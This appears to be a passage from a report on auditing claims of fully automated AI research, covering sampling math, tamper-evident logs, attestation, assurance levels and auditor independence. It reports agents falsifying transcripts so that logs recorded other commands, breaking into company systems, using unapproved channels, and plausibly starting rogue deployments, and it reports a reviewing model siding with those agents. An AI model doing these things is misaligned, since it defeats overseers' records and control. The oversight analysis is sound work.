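| Contractors | Labelling data or reviewing results | Contracts | Payments during and after the period |
| Meetings | Agreeing on an idea that someone later types in as a goal | Calendars and minutes | Private interviews |

The auditor then compares the agents' logs with the computing cluster's records. Suppose the logs account for 41,200 jobs, but the cluster recorded 41,260. Technicians can show that 45 of the extra jobs were hardware tests. The other 15 came from the account of a researcher who had none of the three permitted roles. They may be harmless, but the auditor should read all 15. The auditor should also check payroll. If the company still employs 380 technical staff and only 12 of them had permitted roles, the auditor should find out what the other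 368 did for six months.

Matching finds work that someone left out of a record. The auditor finds human ideas inside the recorded work by selecting decisions and tracing each one to its origin. Suppose an agent stopped a training run in April because another agent had warned about duplicated data in a memo. The memo cites an experiment whose plan came from a file that a researcher edited in March. The first agent's log for April would show no human help, even though the idea came from a person.

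Interviews may uncover help that left no record. The auditor should choose the interviewees and talk to them without managers present. Asking "What happened the last time the agents got stuck?" is probably more useful than asking "Did you intervene?", because people may not think of a quick suggestion as an intervention. Under the PCAOB standard, questioning staff is never enough evidence by itself.

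How an interviewer follows up can also affect the answers. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it received only summaries of the follow-ups. An auditor should also question some of the people who initially answered "unlikely".

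Finally, the company replays part of the work while the auditor watches. The agents start again from the same files, with the same model and budget, and nobody may help them. The agents won't repeat every step, because language models involve some randomness, so the auditor should run several replays and compare the range of results with the original. If the original was much better than every replay, someone may have helped the first time, or the company may have published its luckiest run. The company must also keep the model available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could not question it.

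Watching live work can mislead an auditor, because people may behave differently when observed. Researchers who normally correct the agents ten times a day might stop for a week. But if progress also drops that week, the auditor learns something about how much the corrections mattered.

These steps establish who contributed but not how much slower the research would have been without those people, which the claim also covers. If the company ran a trial without people, the auditor would check that the company followed the trial's rules. If the company has only an estimate, the auditor can test its assumptions but should make clear in the opinion how much the result depends on them.

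### How many decisions to check

Suppose the company's agents made 40,000 recorded decisions in the six months, each starting, stopping or changing an experiment. Nobody could trace them all by hand, so an auditor would use audit sampling, which PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as testing only some of the items to evaluate a characteristic of the whole.

If people had intervened in 1% of decisions, a decision picked at random would be free of intervention 99% of the time, and a sample of *n* decisions would contain no intervention with probability 0.99^*n*. The auditor wants this probability to be no more than 5%:

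*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor needs to check 299 decisions. If people intervened in none of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that people intervened in fewer than 1% of all decisions.

That assumes the auditor recognizes every intervention in the sample. If the auditor notices each one only 70% of the time, the chance of finding one in any given decision falls from 1% to 0.7%, and the sample has to grow to 427 decisions (ln 0.05 / ln 0.993 ≈ 426.5).

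| Chance of noticing an intervention | Decisions needed, with none found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 70% | 427 |
| 60% | 498 |
| 10% | 2,995 |
| 0% | No sample is large enough |

The company could estimate the chance of noticing a human intervention by planting some, much as it might plant errors to test its reviewers. Since noticing 70 of 100 planted interventions could again mean a true rate of only 60%, it would be safer to examine 498 decisions. But if the company planted interventions only where the logs could record them, the test would not measure the chance of noticing advice given over lunch. That kind of help belongs in the last row, because an auditor could trace all 40,000 decisions and find no sign of it.

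The work is manageable. If tracing one decision takes four hours, tracing all 427 takes 1,708 hours, or about seven weeks for a team of six.

A company could still pass this test if its researchers stepped in more than twice a day, because one percent of 40,000 is 400 interventions. To be 95% confident of catching a single intervention among the 40,000, the auditor would have to examine 38,000 of them. Sampling can therefore support a claim that human help was rare, but realistically not that there was none.

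A random sample is also likely to miss important decisions that are rare. If six of the 40,000 decisions divided computing power among research programs, a sample of 299 would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them. The PCAOB standard allows auditors to examine every item in a small group of large ones. The auditor should do that with these six decisions and sample randomly from the rest. The auditor cannot use findings about decisions picked for their importance to estimate how often people intervened in the others.

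### Records that are hard to fake

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the records. A tamper-evident log makes changes visible. Software gives each entry a short fingerprint, called a hash, which it calculates from both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone deletes entry 500, the later fingerprints no longer match the log. The company could hide the deletion by recalculating them all, so it should send the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day. After that, it can't rewrite earlier entries without the auditor noticing.

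An auditor who has a fingerprint of the log can check that the entries have not changed since the fingerprint was received, but not that they were true when written or that the log includes everything that happened.

A log entry may be false even if nobody at the company intends to deceive. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some managed to run one command while the transcript recorded another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained such substitutions. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler substitutions. Fingerprints would not have exposed the false entries, because they only show whether an entry changed after it was recorded. The program that writes the log should therefore run on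 a system that the agents cannot change.

Hardware attestation can show which program was running. A chip with this feature holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. The auditor checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer. If it matches, and nobody has tampered with the chip, the company loaded the approved logging program, not an altered copy.

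An auditor also needs to know whether the records cover all the company's chips and what they did. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips. From January to June they could supply

10,000 chips × 181 days × 24 hours = 43.44 million chip-hours

If recorded jobs account for 41 million and repairs and idle time for another 1.9 million, 0.54 million are unaccounted for. That is only 1.2% of the total, but a team could do a lot of unrecorded research with it, since it is almost 40 times what Prime Intellect used for its two weeks of speedrun research in May 2026.

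A person can contribute an idea without using any chip-hours. Suppose a researcher works out at home that the agents should drop a certain dataset, and a manager adds this to the next quarterly goal. The message log, the chips' software reports and the chip-hour totals would all be accurate, even though someone had supplied a research idea through a role that was supposed to set only the direction. Technical records can show whose account sent the message, but only an auditor who understands the research could notice that the goal included a solution as well as a direction.

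### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies, with greater access at each level. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Access to the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment |
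| 2 (moderate) | Months, $1 million or more | Computing records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment |
| 3 (high) | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, major decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Collusion, or sabotage of the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

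The audit levels are meant for claims about safety and security, and the four kinds of risk they cover don't include whether people still do the research. But an audit of full automation would need many of the same records. A level 1 audit would add little to the company's own announcement, because the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. A level 2 audit might catch an honest mistake, such as a team forgetting to count its contractors. If the company has a strong reason to hide human involvement, the audit needs to be at least level 3, because level 2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

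In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was the highest anyone had achieved. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. If companies and funders soon invested heavily, they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Several coauthors work for organizations, including METR and UL Solutions, that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain work from such a scheme. That's a reason to check the case for it carefully, though people who do evaluations also know best what access they lack.

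Hardware checks add little to the detection of hidden advice, even at level 4. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers are more likely to reveal it. Both become less promising when fewer people know about the advice, and at a nearly automated laboratory only two or three people might know.

### What METR has been able to check

METR has done much of the outside checking at AI companies so far. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Its work in 2026 came closer to auditing, but none of it tested a claim of full automation.

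When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it could read a confidential supplement that included the survey questions and results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Through private correspondence with Anthropic, METR learned of the miscounted survey answer, a small error that readers of the published report could not have found. METR expected the company to correct the report.

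On May 19, METR published a pilot report on the risk that AI agents inside leading companies would slip out of control. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone knowing. The four competitors let the same outsider examine their unreleased models, though METR was not studying who does the research.

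The August investigation at OpenAI examined a single event in more depth. Wijk and Cotra, both from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company, though they had planned to spend two. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

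OpenAI defined the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were outside the scope. Limiting the scope this way may have been a sensible way to get quick answers about one attack, but it would be a serious flaw in an audit of full automation, because a company that chooses the dates can leave out a month when its researchers had to rescue a training run.

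There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyze it, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. Some of the analysis was wrong, and one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack itself, though in only about 5% of the cases. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

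An auditor at a fully automated laboratory would probably need an AI model to help read the large volume of text. Using a model from a different developer would reduce the risk that it favors or cooperates with the agents it is checking. The auditor's own staff should still trace a random sample by hand and report how often they disagreed with the model.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives those firms a reason to avoid upsetting them. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from companies for such assessments. It says that it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which was worth roughly $400,000 at OpenAI in August.

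An investigator who depends on a company for access can be influenced even without being paid. Wijk and colleagues disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They were right to tell readers, but an investigator who needs an invitation for the next job is not fully independent. A legal right of access would help more than another conflict-of-interest policy.

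Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait a set period before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. At level 3, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. For example, every leading AI company could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose the auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

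The right to publish matters as much as the money. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. In August, OpenAI could redact any confidential information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers learn more from such a statement than from blacked-out passages. For a claim of full automation, the contract should also guarantee that the auditor can publish its opinion, the level of assurance and a list of refused requests.

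Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may. The auditor should then decline to confirm that the research is fully automated, though the company's refusal wouldn't prove that people were secretly doing it.

### Confidential records and pooled figures

A company's strongest objection to an audit is that the records would reveal how it does its research, and this danger is real. Brundage and colleagues mention that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and an auditor who works for several competitors might carry ideas from one to another. They propose copying the arrangements companies use before a merger, when a small "clean team" reads the confidential files and stays out of any decision where the knowledge would give one side an advantage.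 Auditors could work at the company's offices or on its monitored computers, and each could be given access to only part of the operation.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar rules. METR assigns information to six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a code name. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it, so a company could reasonably keep its most valuable methods from all but one or two auditors.

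Employees may object too, since an audit of human contributions would examine their messages, calendars and working hours. An auditor could begin with records of who contacted the agents and when, and read private messages only for the decisions in the sample. This would miss some conversations, and the auditor should mention that limitation in the final opinion.

Companies that won't publish their own figures might agree to pooled reporting, in which an auditor collects confidential figures from several companies and publishes only a combined result. Suppose agents finished 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% of research projects without any intervention at four companies. The published average would be 35%, which would hide the company at 80%, the one that mattered most. The figures would not be very secret either, because the company at 10% could work out that its three competitors averaged about 43%.

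Publishing how many companies fall into each range would be more useful, for example that one of the four is above 75%. Governments would know that a company was nearing full automation, even though the public would not know which one. But a pooled figure can't confirm or refute a company's announcement that its own research is fully automated. For that, the auditor needs permission to publish a result naming the company.
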